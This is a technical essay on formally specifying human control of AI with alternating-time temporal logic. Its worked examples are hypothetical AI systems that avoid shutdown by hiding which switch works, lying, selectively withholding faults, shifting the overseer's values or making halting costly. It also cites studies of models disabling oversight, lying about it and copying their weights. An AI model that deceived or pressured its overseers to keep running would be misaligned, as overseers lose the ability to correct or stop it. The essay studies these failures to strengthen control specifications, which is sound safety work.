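# Specifying Human Control of AI So That Manipulation Does Not Satisfy It

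## Logics of what agents can bring about

Human control of an AI system usually means that the people who answer for the system, its overseers, can stop it or correct it. Checking a design for such control requires an exact statement of it. The common statement is a claim about ability, that whatever the system does, the overseers have some course of action that ends with the system halted. A system that lies to its overseers, or talks them out of stopping it, doesn't change their ability to stop it, so the claim stays true even though the control is not worth much. What to add to the claim is partly a technical question, and it depends on the logic used to write the claim.

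That logic is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002; conference version 1997) introduced it for ordinary hardware and software, with worked examples that include a railway crossing and a protocol for sending messages. Older temporal logics describe a system's runs, which are the complete, endless sequences of states it can pass through. They suit a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. The behaviour of an open system also depends on choices made by its environment, so one also wants to ask whether a component can make its own choices so that some property holds whatever the environment does.

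### States, moves and strategies

ATL formulas are true or false at the states of a concurrent game structure. The structure has a finite set of agents, a set of states (finite in the original definition), and a list of basic propositions. Each state is labeled with the propositions true there. At every state, each agent has at least one available move. The agents move at the same time, and a transition function takes the current state and one move per agent and returns exactly one next state.

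In this example, an AI system, s, can run on either of two servers, and an overseer, h, can cut power to the left server, the right one, both or neither. In each round, the system stays on its current server or moves to the other. A cut lasts one round. If the system ends the round on a server without power, it shuts down and stays off. There are three states: L (running on the left), R (running on the right) and H (halted). From L, the moves combine as follows.

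| Overseer's move | System stays | System moves across |
|---|---|---|
| wait | L | R |
| cut left | H | R |
| cut right | L | H |
| cut both | H | H |

The table for R is the mirror image. At H, each agent's only move is to idle, which leads back to H. The proposition "running" is true at L and R, "halted" is true at H, and "left" is true only at L.

A strategy is a function that gives an agent's move for every finite history of states. When the members of a group A fix their strategies, the runs that remain possible are the outcomes of those strategies. If the overseer's strategy is to wait forever, the outcomes from L are all the infinite sequences of L and R that begin with L, since the system can move freely between them. If her strategy is to cut both servers at once, the only outcome is L followed by H forever.

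### Reading the formulas

The temporal operators describe a run. Xφ means that φ holds at the next state, Fφ that φ holds now or at some later state, and Gφ that φ holds now and at every later state. (F can be defined from another temporal operator, φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ".) ATL puts a strategic operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, in front of each temporal operator, where A is a group of agents, or coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is true at a state q when the members of A have strategies such that every outcome from q reaches a state where φ holds. The clauses for X and G are analogous.

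⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted means that the overseer has a strategy that ensures the system eventually halts, whatever the system does. The formula is true at L because cutting both servers halts the system.

Formulas also nest. Alur and colleagues specify a railway crossing, with a train and a gate controller as the two agents, partly by

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out).

Here ∅ is the empty coalition, which has no moves to fix, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ ranges over all runs. The formula means that on every run and at every moment, if the train is outside the gate and has no permission to enter, the controller has a strategy from then on that keeps the train outside, whatever the train does. The inner operator is evaluated afresh at each state, so what the controller did earlier matters only through the state it led to.

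### Some strategy against every behaviour

The meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ depends on the order of two quantifiers. There is a strategy for A such that, for all behaviour of the others, the goal comes about. Reversing the quantifiers gives a much weaker claim, that for any behaviour of the others there is some strategy for A that would have worked.

The two servers show the difference once the overseer can no longer cut both at once. Cutting the left server halts the system if it stays there in the coming round, and cutting the right one halts it if it moves. No single cut works in both cases, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is false at L. Having more rounds does not help, because for any fixed plan the overseer follows, there is a run on which the system is always on a server that is not being cut. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is therefore false too.

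The system has no guarantee either. For any fixed plan it adopts, some sequence of cuts defeats that plan, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G running is also false. Alur and colleagues give an abstract example of such a stalemate and note that it cannot occur when agents take turns, because one side or the other then always has a winning strategy.

An overseer who tossed a coin to choose between left and right would catch the system with probability one half each round, so the probability that it was still running after ten rounds would be about one in a thousand. ATL does not take these probabilities into account. A strategy in ATL picks a definite move, and it fails if even one possible outcome contains no halt. Each of her available moves is a single cut, so every strategy she has allows such an outcome, and the formula stays false. Jamroga and Penczek acknowledge in their lecture notes, *Specification and Verification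 of Multi-Agent Systems*, that this is a crude sort of game theory: worst-case analysis with goals that an agent either attains or misses.

The overseer's ability to halt the system does not imply that she will halt it. When she has her fourth move back, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true at L, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted ("on every run the system halts") is false there, because she may wait forever, and L, L, L, … is a legitimate run.

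Even a complete list of possible runs does not determine what an agent can bring about. Alur and colleagues describe two structures in which a process controls a variable x and its environment controls a variable y. In the first, the environment must choose y independently of the process's choice of x in the same step; in the second, it may make y depend on the new value of x. The two structures have exactly the same runs from each state, but the environment has a strategy to keep x and y equal throughout only in the second, where it can respond to the process's choice.

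### Coalition logic, and how much memory a strategy needs

Interest in a logic of ability predates ATL. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote in 1969 that a program would need formal concepts of causality, ability and knowledge to infer that a strategy will achieve a goal (recounted in Jamroga 2015, *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*). The logician Marc Pauly independently developed coalition logic, which treats ability in much the same way as ATL. Coalition logic's one special formula, [A]φ, is true at a state when the coalition A has a joint move that guarantees φ at the next state, whatever the other agents do. In ATL notation this is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, so coalition logic is the one-step part of ATL.

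Under one of Pauly's axioms, if one group can force φ and a second group that shares no members with it can force ψ, then together they can force both. No group can force a contradiction. So if the overseer can force a halt in the next step, the system cannot force itself to keep running in that step. The same reasoning applies over the long run. Where ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true, the system has no strategy that keeps it running whatever the overseer does. If it keeps running anyway, the overseer has not followed a strategy that would have halted it.

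The strategies defined so far assume perfect recall, so they can depend on the whole history. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, so it picks the same move whenever that state recurs. In plain ATL, where agents see the current state, the same formulas are true with either kind of strategy. The choice can matter in ATL\*, a richer language that lets one strategy serve a combination of temporal goals. In Jamroga's example, a robot can either clean or deliver from its starting state and must at some point do each. It needs memory to do both, because a memoryless strategy makes the same choice each time the robot returns to that state.

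### What agents know and what they believe

All this assumes perfect information, meaning that every agent always knows the current state. An agent need not know what the others are choosing at that moment, and the overseer above did not. With perfect information, a strategy can assign any available move to any state. Under imperfect information, an agent may be unable to tell some states apart, so it needs what logicians call a uniform strategy, which picks the same move in all the states the agent can't distinguish. Memory can then matter even in plain ATL, because an agent that remembers the history may be able to tell apart two states that currently look the same.

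To represent this, we add to the structure a relation for each agent that links the states the agent cannot distinguish. One way to define the relation is to give each agent a local state, such as the contents of the overseer's screen, and link two states of the whole system whenever the agent's local state is the same in both. If the overseer's screen shows only whether the system is running, she cannot distinguish L from R, but she can distinguish H from both.

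Near the end of their paper, Alur and colleagues treat imperfect information slightly differently, by listing the propositions that each agent can observe. They also rule out formulas that give an agent a goal it cannot observe, because the agent could never tell whether it had succeeded. This rule would exclude a formula that gives an overseer the goal of halting the system if the overseer cannot see whether the system has halted.

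An agent knows φ at a state, written K with a subscript for the agent, when φ is true in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from it. At L the overseer knows that the system is running, since that is true at both L and R, but she does not know that it is on the left. Knowledge operators can be nested. If the system can see where it is, K_s ¬K_h left is true at L, which means the system knows that the overseer does not know it is on the left. The modeller, who draws the structure, can see every state and which states each agent can distinguish.

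Knowledge in this sense is always true. An agent knows what holds in every state she cannot distinguish from the actual one, and the actual state is itself one of these. This suits many engineering purposes, but K cannot represent the false beliefs of a deceived person. In a model with knowledge alone, an AI system can leave its overseer unsure but cannot make her believe something false.

Belief uses the same kind of definition over a different relation. Jamroga and Penczek set out the general pattern, truth in every state that a given relation makes accessible, and list knowledge and belief as two of its readings. An agent believes φ at a state when φ is true in every state that the agent considers possible there. The important change is that the states an agent considers possible need not include the actual one. (One does have to require that there be at least one such state, or the agent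 would believe everything, contradictions included.)

Suppose the overseer's screen now has a field for the system's location, and the system moves to the right-hand server while the field still reads "left". She trusts the screen, so the only state she considers possible is L, although the actual state is R. B_h left is therefore true at R even though "left" is false there, which is how the model represents her mistaken belief. If she now cuts the left server and the system stays where it is, it keeps running. If she had been unsure whether the state was L or R, she might have cut both servers.

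### What the models leave out

A bare concurrent game structure does not represent beliefs or preferences, such as the system's preference to keep running or the overseer's preference to avoid a costly interruption. Jamroga shows how to add payoffs by labelling states with propositions, one for each combination of agent and amount. For example, one outcome of a two-player game carries the labels "player 1 gets 0" and "player 2 gets 5". Belief relations can be added just as easily.

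Neither addition by itself changes the truth of a formula such as ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted. The clause for ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ requires only that the overseer have a strategy that works against all behaviour by the other agents, whatever the overseer believes and whatever anyone's payoffs are. An overseer who believes that the system is harmless and one who strongly prefers to keep it on therefore have the same abilities in ATL. Beliefs and preferences matter only if the specification mentions them or if one changes the meaning of the strategic operator.

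## Writing the control formula and testing it on five manipulative systems

The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted concerns one moment. If it is true when a run begins, the overseer can stop the system from there, but she might lose that ability an hour later. A specification of lasting control therefore puts the claim about her ability inside a claim about all runs:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(running → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted).

The control formula means that on every run, whenever the system is running, the overseer has a strategy from that moment on that ends in a halt, whatever the system does.

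Alur and colleagues use the same nested structure for computers in which several processors share memory, to require that no processor ever reaches a point where it can never again read or write a memory cell. An older logic without agents could require only that the processor gets access in some possible continuation, which can hold even when access depends on the other processors' cooperation. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do. Similarly, an off-switch that works only while the AI system cooperates would satisfy the older kind of formula but not the control formula.

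The outer operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is strict because it ranges over all runs, including those on which the overseer acts foolishly. If one of her possible moves gives the system the only key, then on some run the system is operating and she can't stop it. The control formula is therefore false from the start, even if she would never make that move. The formula requires that people be unable to give up their ability to stop the system, but it doesn't require anyone to use that ability.

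This is usually no problem for ordinary machines. Alur and colleagues also express controllability as a claim about ability, namely that a controller has a strategy that keeps the machine in its safe states. Checking the claim involves computing such a strategy, which an engineer can then build into a controller. But nobody can install a strategy in a human overseer, who chooses her actions based on what she believes and wants, and an AI system may be able to change both.

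### Definitions of control in policy documents

Legal duties now depend on what "loss of control" means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. It also found no common definition clear enough to act on. Most definitions in use nevertheless describe an ability.

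The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines control as the ability to influence what a system does "in a desired way", which includes correcting or stopping a system that acts in unwanted ways. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described control as the ability to exercise oversight over a system and to adjust or halt it. The European code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

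These definitions have roughly the form of the control formula. "Ability" corresponds to the strategic operator, and "reliably" to the requirement that the strategy work whatever the system does. Replacing "halted" with another goal gives formulas for "adjust" or "direct".

On a more generous reading of the definitions, a person who has heard only lies about a system is arguably unable to halt it when it acts in unwanted ways, because she can't tell when it is doing so. The 2025 wording suggests this reading by mentioning oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does too, since it describes loss of control as beginning once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. But on this reading, control also requires that overseers be well informed, and a formal specification has to state that additional condition.

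*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) starts from a different notion of control. It notes that in engineering, control usually means managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances. If a system talks its overseers out of a halt they needed, control in this sense has failed, even though the switch works.

### Why manipulation leaves the formula true

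To see why the control formula misses such cases, we can divide each state of the model into two parts. The physical part covers facts such as whether the system is running and which switches work. The attitude part covers what the agents believe and prefer. We assume that each agent's available moves and the next state's physical part depend only on the current physical part and the moves the agents choose.

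To find exactly the states where ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true in a finite structure, we start with the set of halted states. We then add every state at which the overseer has a move that leads into the set whatever the others do, and repeat until no more states qualify. Each step uses only labels, moves and transitions, so two states with the same physical part either enter the set at the same step or both stay out, however much the overseer's beliefs and preferences differ between them.

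The outer part of the control formula requires every reachable running state to be in this set. Changing someone's beliefs or preferences removes no moves, so the same physical situations remain reachable. Such a change therefore can't make the control formula false as long as it leaves everyone's moves and their physical effects the same.

One way to resist this argument is to model a persuaded overseer by deleting the moves she will no longer choose. Some logics treat commitment to a strategy this way. *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) instead keeps the moves and only marks which ones each agent intends, because people can revise their intentions. On this view, a change of intention should affect only the "soft" part of the system, which represents attitudes, and leave its "hard" structure unchanged.

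They illustrate the difference with a rocket that stands in London without fuel. Two agents who could together refuel it and fly it to Paris can instead do nothing, forever. The rocket then never leaves, although at every moment they could still change their minds and fly it. The corresponding formula for an overseer is

⟨⟨h⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted),

which means that she can let the system run forever while keeping the ability to halt it throughout. A system that persuades her to wait forever brings about just such a run. In logics that delete the unintended moves, Jamroga and colleagues point out, no model could contain agents who follow one strategy permanently and yet retain the physical ability to do otherwise.

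Some influence takes away the overseer's ability to halt the system, and the control formula detects it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. Disabling the mechanism can remove the overseer's only way to halt the system, which makes the formula false. The false statements don't remove that ability, so a model that only made false statements would still satisfy the formula. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own weights. If "halted" means that no copy is running, the switch on the original server is then no longer enough to halt the system.

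The overseer can also lose a move through persuasion, as when the system talks them into dismantling the switch. If the model includes that possibility, the formula is false from the start, for the same reason as in the surrendered key case.

Policy documents describe a related situation, passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. In active loss of control, by contrast, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes two causes of passive loss of control from the 2025 report: people trust the system more than they should, or its decisions become too complex or numerous to oversee. In either case, the off-switch may still work. If control is only the ability to halt the system, these people still have it, which conflicts with calling their situation a loss of control. A manipulative system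 can actively produce the same situation by manipulating its overseers into leaving a working off-switch alone.

### A running example

In this hypothetical example, an overseer supervises an AI system in rounds. At the start of each round, there is a 0.2 probability that the system is faulty, and the system makes a move, such as sending a report. The overseer then decides whether to let it continue for that round or halt it permanently.

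Letting a sound system continue is worth +10 to her, and letting a faulty one continue is worth −100. Halting is worth 0. She judges each decision by its own round, and the damage from a fault comes to light too late to help her with later decisions. (A concurrent game structure has no probabilities, so "chance" is a further agent in it, whose moves decide whether there is a fault. The probabilities and payoffs help to predict what the overseer will do, and the control formula ignores them.)

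If the overseer has no information, continuing is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

on average, so she halts and gets 0. If the system honestly reports whether it is faulty, she lets it continue when it is sound and halts it otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Honest reports are therefore worth 8 to her.

Now suppose the system tends to act in ways that keep it running. If it says nothing, the uninformed overseer halts it at the first decision. An honest system gets through a decision with probability 0.8, and each of the five systems below does so with a higher probability.

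The concealing system has two off-switches, only one of which works at a time. Before each decision, it resets which one works and hides the setting. The overseer has time to press one switch per round. The system reports its faults honestly, so she knows when to halt it but not which switch to press. If the resets are as random as coin tosses, she presses the wrong switch for half of the faults, and the arrangement is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2 to her.

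The lying system reports "sound" in every round, and the overseer believes it. She expects each round to be worth 10, but the actual average is −12. If she knew the report was always the same, she would ignore it and halt the system.

The selectively silent system never says anything false. It reports 60% of its faults, and she halts it when it does. It says nothing about the other 40%, and nothing when it is sound. In a given round, the probability of silence from a sound system is 0.8 and the probability of silence about a fault is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Given silence, the probability of a fault is therefore 0.08/0.88, or one in eleven. Continuing is then worth

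10/11 × 10 + 1/11 × (−100) = 0,

exactly as much as halting, and by stipulation she continues when the two are equal. The overseer may understand all this perfectly, and her estimate of one in eleven is correct. If the system hid any more of its faults, silence would become a reason to halt, so 40% is the most it can get away with. Averaged over all rounds, its reports are worth 0 to her, which is what she would get with no reports at all.

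The overseer learns nothing about faults from the preference-shifting system. Instead, over many conversations, the system moves her valuation of letting a faulty system continue from −100 to −30. She now values continuing at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = +2, so she continues in every round. By her original valuation, she loses 12 per round on average.

The costly-halt system gives no information either. It makes halting worse for her, for instance by taking over services that her organisation can't do without. Halting is then worth −20 to her and continuing −12, so she continues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes reliance on an AI system for important functions among the factors in people's practical capacity to intervene, and notes that control can become difficult while shutdown remains possible.

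| System | What the overseer does | Probability that the system continues at a decision | Share of faults that she fails to halt | Average value to her, by her original valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (for comparison) | halts when it reports a fault | 0.80 | none | +8 |
| Concealing | presses a switch at random when it reports a fault | 0.90 | 50% | −2 |
| Lying | always continues | 1.00 | 100% | −12 |
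| Selectively silent | halts when it reports a fault | 0.88 | 40% | 0 |
| Preference-shifting | always continues | 1.00 | 100% | −12 |
| Costly-halt | always continues | 1.00 | 100% | −12 |

"Manipulative" describes the five systems only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. The lying system clearly fits this definition, but an overseer facing the costly-halt system understands her position completely, so "pressure" might be a better word there. The five belong together because each completes faulty rounds that the overseer would have stopped if she had had honest information, a known switch, her original values and a free halt.

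### All five satisfy the control formula

Four of the systems each have a single switch, and pressing it at a decision halts the system, regardless of what the system has reported, what the overseer now thinks of faults, or what she loses by halting it. From any other running state, the next decision is one step away. So at every reachable running state she has a strategy that ends in a halt: press the switch at the next decision.

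In ATL with perfect information, the overseer has a strategy that halts the concealing system at the next decision, even though she can't see which switch works. The strategy is "press the left switch where the left one works, and the right switch where the right one works." ATL allows this because a strategy may depend on the current state, and which switch works is already part of that state each time she decides. The overseer who could cut power to only one of two servers had no such strategy, because the system chose its server at the same moment as she chose which one to cut.

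The honest system satisfies the formula too, so the formula can't tell it from the other five.

Adding the fault as a condition doesn't help. The glossary definition mentions halting a system that "acts in unwanted ways", which suggests the formula

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((running ∧ faulty) → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted).

This is weaker than the control formula because it requires the ability to halt only when there is a fault. All five systems also satisfy it.

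### Requiring an outcome instead

An alternative is to require that the system be halted, without referring to anyone's ability to halt it. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G halted means that the system is halted at every moment of every run. A running system cannot satisfy it through persuasion, but only a system that is never switched on satisfies it. In the example, the overseer would get 0 in every round and give up the 8 that an honest system is worth to her. The weaker ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted, which requires every run to halt at some point, is hardly better, because a timer that stops sound and faulty systems alike after ten years satisfies it.

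What the overseer needs is that the system is halted if it is faulty. For the example, the target is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((decision ∧ faulty) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X halted),

where "decision" is true at the states where the overseer chooses. It means that whenever she faces a decision about a faulty system, the next state is a halt. The target says nothing about sound systems, so a system halted at every decision would satisfy it too. Its usefulness depends on leaving sound systems running, which is why the example keeps track of value as well.

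However, requiring the target to hold on all runs is too strong even for the honest system, because the overseer could read an honest report of a fault and let the system continue anyway. An automatic cut-off would rule out such runs, but it would need a reliable fault detector, which would leave the overseer little to do.

The target therefore has to apply to the runs that the overseer's actual behavior produces. The logic of Jamroga and colleagues has an operator that evaluates a formula assuming that particular agents follow particular strategies. The target is true when the honest system follows its reporting policy and the overseer halts it whenever it reports a fault. For each of the five other systems, if the system follows its own policy and the overseer responds as in the table, some fault gets past a decision, so the target is false.

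All six systems satisfy the control formula, but only the honest one satisfies the target once behaviour is taken into account. To close this gap, a specification needs a condition that makes the overseer use her ability when there is a fault. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) includes a ban on manipulating the programmers among its requirements, but a formal specification would still have to define what the ban covers.

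### Whether ability is all that a specification should promise

Some designers would deliberately leave the gap open, because they can take responsibility for a switch but not for the judgement of the person who holds it. *Position* (2026), which calls for control to be enforceable while a system runs, defines a controllable system as one that higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect, and that works normally when no such signal is active. A system still meets this definition if nobody sends the signal. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which defines control as being able to steer a system to the states one desires, accepts that such control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. Another reason to leave the gap open is that a specification that guaranteed the right outcome whatever the overseer decided would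 in effect take the decision away from her.

On this view, the five systems are examples of bad decisions rather than bad control. The view is right about an overseer who ignores an honest report of a fault, but it is much less convincing when the system itself caused the bad decision. A car maker doesn't promise that drivers will brake in time, but it is responsible for a speedometer that always shows 30. A specification can likewise restrict what the system reports, what it hides and what burdens it creates, while leaving the decision to the overseer.

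A more basic reply is that control includes choosing goals. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They hold that being able to choose what to do matters as much as being able to do it. On their account, people in control must be able to set and reset goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit their own.

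Several of the test systems do not leave the overseer in control in this sense. The lying and selectively silent systems interfere with sensing. Chin and colleagues list distortion and insufficient detail among the possible failures of sensing. The concealing system interferes with intervention. Under the costly-halt system, the overseer can no longer reach the goal of avoiding a loss, since she loses 12 on average if she continues and 20 if she halts.

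It is harder to show that the preference-shifting system fails this definition. After the shift, the overseer wants the system to continue, and it continues, so she sets a goal and achieves it. Chin and colleagues count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure of goal-setting. But someone has to judge which goals are productive, and the overseer would judge this differently before and after the shift.

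The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer in its definition of human autonomy, which requires people to form and act on their own beliefs, values and goals "free from undue external influence". This restricts how a goal may come about, so it could exclude the shift from −100 to −30. But "undue" is difficult to define, because honest reports also influence the overseer's decision, and those reports make the system worth running.

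## Requiring that overseers know how to halt the system

The concealing system satisfies the control formula because the formula counts the strategy of pressing whichever switch works. The overseer can't carry out that strategy because she can't see which switch works. An obvious repair is to count only the strategies she can follow with the information she has.

Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007), in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate the same fault with a bank robber. He stands in front of a safe whose code only the banker knows, and a wrong code locks him in the vault. In plain ATL, he can open the safe, because typing the correct code counts as one of his strategies. Adding a knowledge operator in front doesn't fix this, since "the robber knows that he can open the safe" is also true. The strategic operator inside still counts strategies he can't execute.

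### One move for all the states that look alike

Alternating-time logics for imperfect information therefore admit only uniform strategies. In the notation of *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023), a uniform strategy s satisfies s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ∼ q′, meaning that the agent can't tell the two states apart. For an overseer with memory, the rule applies to histories, so she makes the same move after any two histories that have looked the same to her at every step.

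At a decision about the concealing system, two states look alike to her.

| Overseer's move | Left switch works | Right switch works |
|---|---|---|
| press left | halted | still running |
| press right | still running | halted |
| wait | still running | still running |

Each column contains a halt, but no row contains two. A strategy that can depend on the hidden setting can halt the system in both columns by using a different row for each. A uniform strategy has to use the same row for both, so it fails to halt the system in at least one of them.

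Further rounds don't help her, because the system resets the switches before each decision. As with the overseer who could cut power to only one server at a time, some run defeats every plan. At the start of a round, before the reset, she therefore has no uniform strategy that guarantees a halt. If we count only uniform strategies, the control formula is false for the concealing system and still true for the honest one. (It also becomes harder for a computer to check.)

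If the system set the switches once and then left them alone, she could press left in one round and right in the next. This strategy is uniform, but it needs memory because everything looks the same after a failed press. It guarantees a halt within two rounds, though she might fail to stop a fault in the first.

### Knowing which strategy works

Having a uniform strategy does not always mean knowing how to succeed. Jamroga and Ågotnes suppose that the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. The robber knows that some such strategy works, but he doesn't know which.

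The overseer is in his position at the moment of decision, when the system has already set the switches and she needs a halt now. If the left switch works, "press left" is a uniform strategy that halts the system, and if the right one works, "press right" is. So the concealing system satisfies

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(decision → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted)

even when only uniform strategies count. Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025), in *Ability and knowledge*, describe such a person as having an ability in a causal sense but not in an epistemic one.

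Logicians call knowledge that some strategy works *de dicto*, and knowledge of a particular strategy that works *de re*. ATL can't express the difference directly, because its strategic operator bundles "there is a strategy" with "whatever the others do". Strategy logic has separate variables for strategies, and epistemic strategy logic adds knowledge operators. Let x stand for a uniform strategy of the overseer and y for the strategies of everyone else. Then the two kinds of knowledge are

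- de dicto: K_h ∃x ∀y X halted
- de re: ∃x K_h ∀y X halted.

The first formula means that in every state she can't rule out, she has a strategy that halts the system at the next step, though the strategy may differ from state to state. The second means that a single strategy halts the system in all of those states. When she makes a decision about the concealing system, only the first formula is true.

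*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) makes the same point with a guessing game. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, then player B picks, and B wins if the numbers differ. B knows that a winning move exists but doesn't know which move it is, so the paper reports that the de re formula fails. However, strategies in that paper may depend on the whole state, including A's hidden number. "Pick the opposite of A's number" is then a single strategy that wins in both states, so on a literal reading the de re formula is true. Belardinelli's later paper, *A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information*, removes this problem by allowing only uniform strategies. A specification needs both uniform strategies and the right order of operators.

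Jamroga and Ågotnes express de re knowledge differently, by evaluating formulas at sets of states, so that one strategy must succeed from every state in the set. Their notation also covers a party that knows a strategy for someone else. In their example, consultants work out a plan that a company's own staff carry out. Similarly, an overseer might follow a shutdown procedure that engineers have worked out. The specification should make clear whether the engineers' knowledge is enough or the overseer must have it too.

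### An operator for knowing how

*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives know-how its own operator, Kh, instead of building it from quantifiers and K. Kh φ is true at a state when the agent has a uniform strategy that, started from any state she can't distinguish from the actual one, always ends after finitely many steps in a state where she knows that φ is true. Each action in the strategy must also be available in every state she can't distinguish from the current one at that point.

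Their example is a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If there is no allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If there is one, pills may fail but surgery works. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the pain, because the test result shows which treatment to choose. Without the test, the doctor knows only that some treatment would work.

An indicator that showed which switch works, in time for the overseer to press it, would do the same for the concealing system. The control formula becomes

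⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(running → Kh halted).

The logic has only one agent, so the AI system's choices appear in it as uncertainty about where the overseer's actions lead.

By the logic's axioms, Kh φ implies that the agent knows that she knows how, so an overseer with this kind of know-how is never unsure whether she has it. Kh φ also implies that she knows how to reach a state where she *knows* φ. A switch that stops the system without changing anything the overseer can observe therefore does not give her Kh halted, because she couldn't tell the halted state from a running one. Finally, if she knows how to get into a position where she will know how, she already knows how, so she need not memorize the shutdown procedure if she knows where to look it up.

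### When there are several overseers

A group can know a strategy in more than one sense. In a variant of the concealing system, four switches are arranged in two rows and two columns, and only the top-left switch currently works. One overseer can see which row the working switch is in, the other can see which column, and they have time to press only one switch.

| Kind of group knowledge | States in which the choice must work | In the example | Is there such a choice? |
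|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | those that no member can rule out | top left | yes |
| Everybody knows | those that at least one member can't rule out | top left, top right, bottom left | no |
| Common | those reachable by any chain of members' uncertainties | all four | no |

The chains in the last row arise because each overseer must also allow for what the other might think possible. If the top-right switch were the working one, as the first overseer thinks possible, the second could not rule out the bottom-right one.

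Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe two doctors in a similar position. Their patient has two health problems. Each doctor is certain of one problem, but the right treatment for it depends on whether the patient also has the other, so neither doctor knows how to treat even the problem they have identified. Once they pool what they know, they know the patient has both problems and can cure them.

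The sense of group knowledge a specification should use depends on whether the overseers can communicate with each other. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this by replacing the single robber in their example with a gang. Robbers who can discuss plans beforehand need something like distributed knowledge, while those who must coordinate on the spot without communicating need something like common knowledge.

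In *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, Farestam and Gurov (2025) study a game in which one agent acts without any information about the state, and the other sees the state perfectly but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They prove that the two can't attain common knowledge of the current state. An operator at the switch and an analyst at a remote monitor would be in much the same position if they lost contact. They might still have distributed know-how, but the operator could not use it. A specification that relies on distributed know-how should therefore also require a channel between the overseers that the AI system can't cut or alter.

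Even common knowledge of what would work may not be enough. Suppose there are two shutdown procedures, and each works only if both overseers follow it. Even if this is common knowledge between them, one may start the first procedure while the other starts the second. They also need to know which strategy the other is actually using. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) represents this kind of knowledge at every level, including what one agent knows about another's knowledge of a third agent's strategy. It shows that common knowledge of strategies is necessary to solve the consensus problem, in which separate agents have to settle on the same value. A joint drill of one procedure is a practical way to give the two overseers common knowledge of their strategies.

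### Strategies simple enough for a person

An overseer may know which strategy works but be unable to carry it out because it is too long or takes too much calculation. *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) replaces the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k, which means that A has a strategy of complexity at most k. A strategy is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent applies the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule is always "otherwise, do nothing". A strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions.

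They give a strategy for buying a train ticket from a machine:

1. if ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected, select a ticket;
2. if ¬ticket ∧ selected, pay;
3. otherwise, do nothing.

The conditions contain five, four and one symbols ("otherwise" counts as one), so the complexity is 10. Dropping "selected" from the second condition lowers the complexity to 8 and doesn't change what the list does, because the first rule already covers the case where no ticket is selected. The operator depends on the simplest list that works, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤8 is true here even for someone who uses the longer list.

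An overseer with one switch can use the strategy "if there is a decision, press the switch; otherwise, do nothing", which has complexity 2. Suppose instead that her screen shows one of 1,000 codes at each decision, and each code requires a different key. If she has the full list of codes and keys, she knows de re how to halt the system, but her strategy needs a rule for each code, so its complexity is more than 1,000. A complexity bound of 20 would exclude this design.

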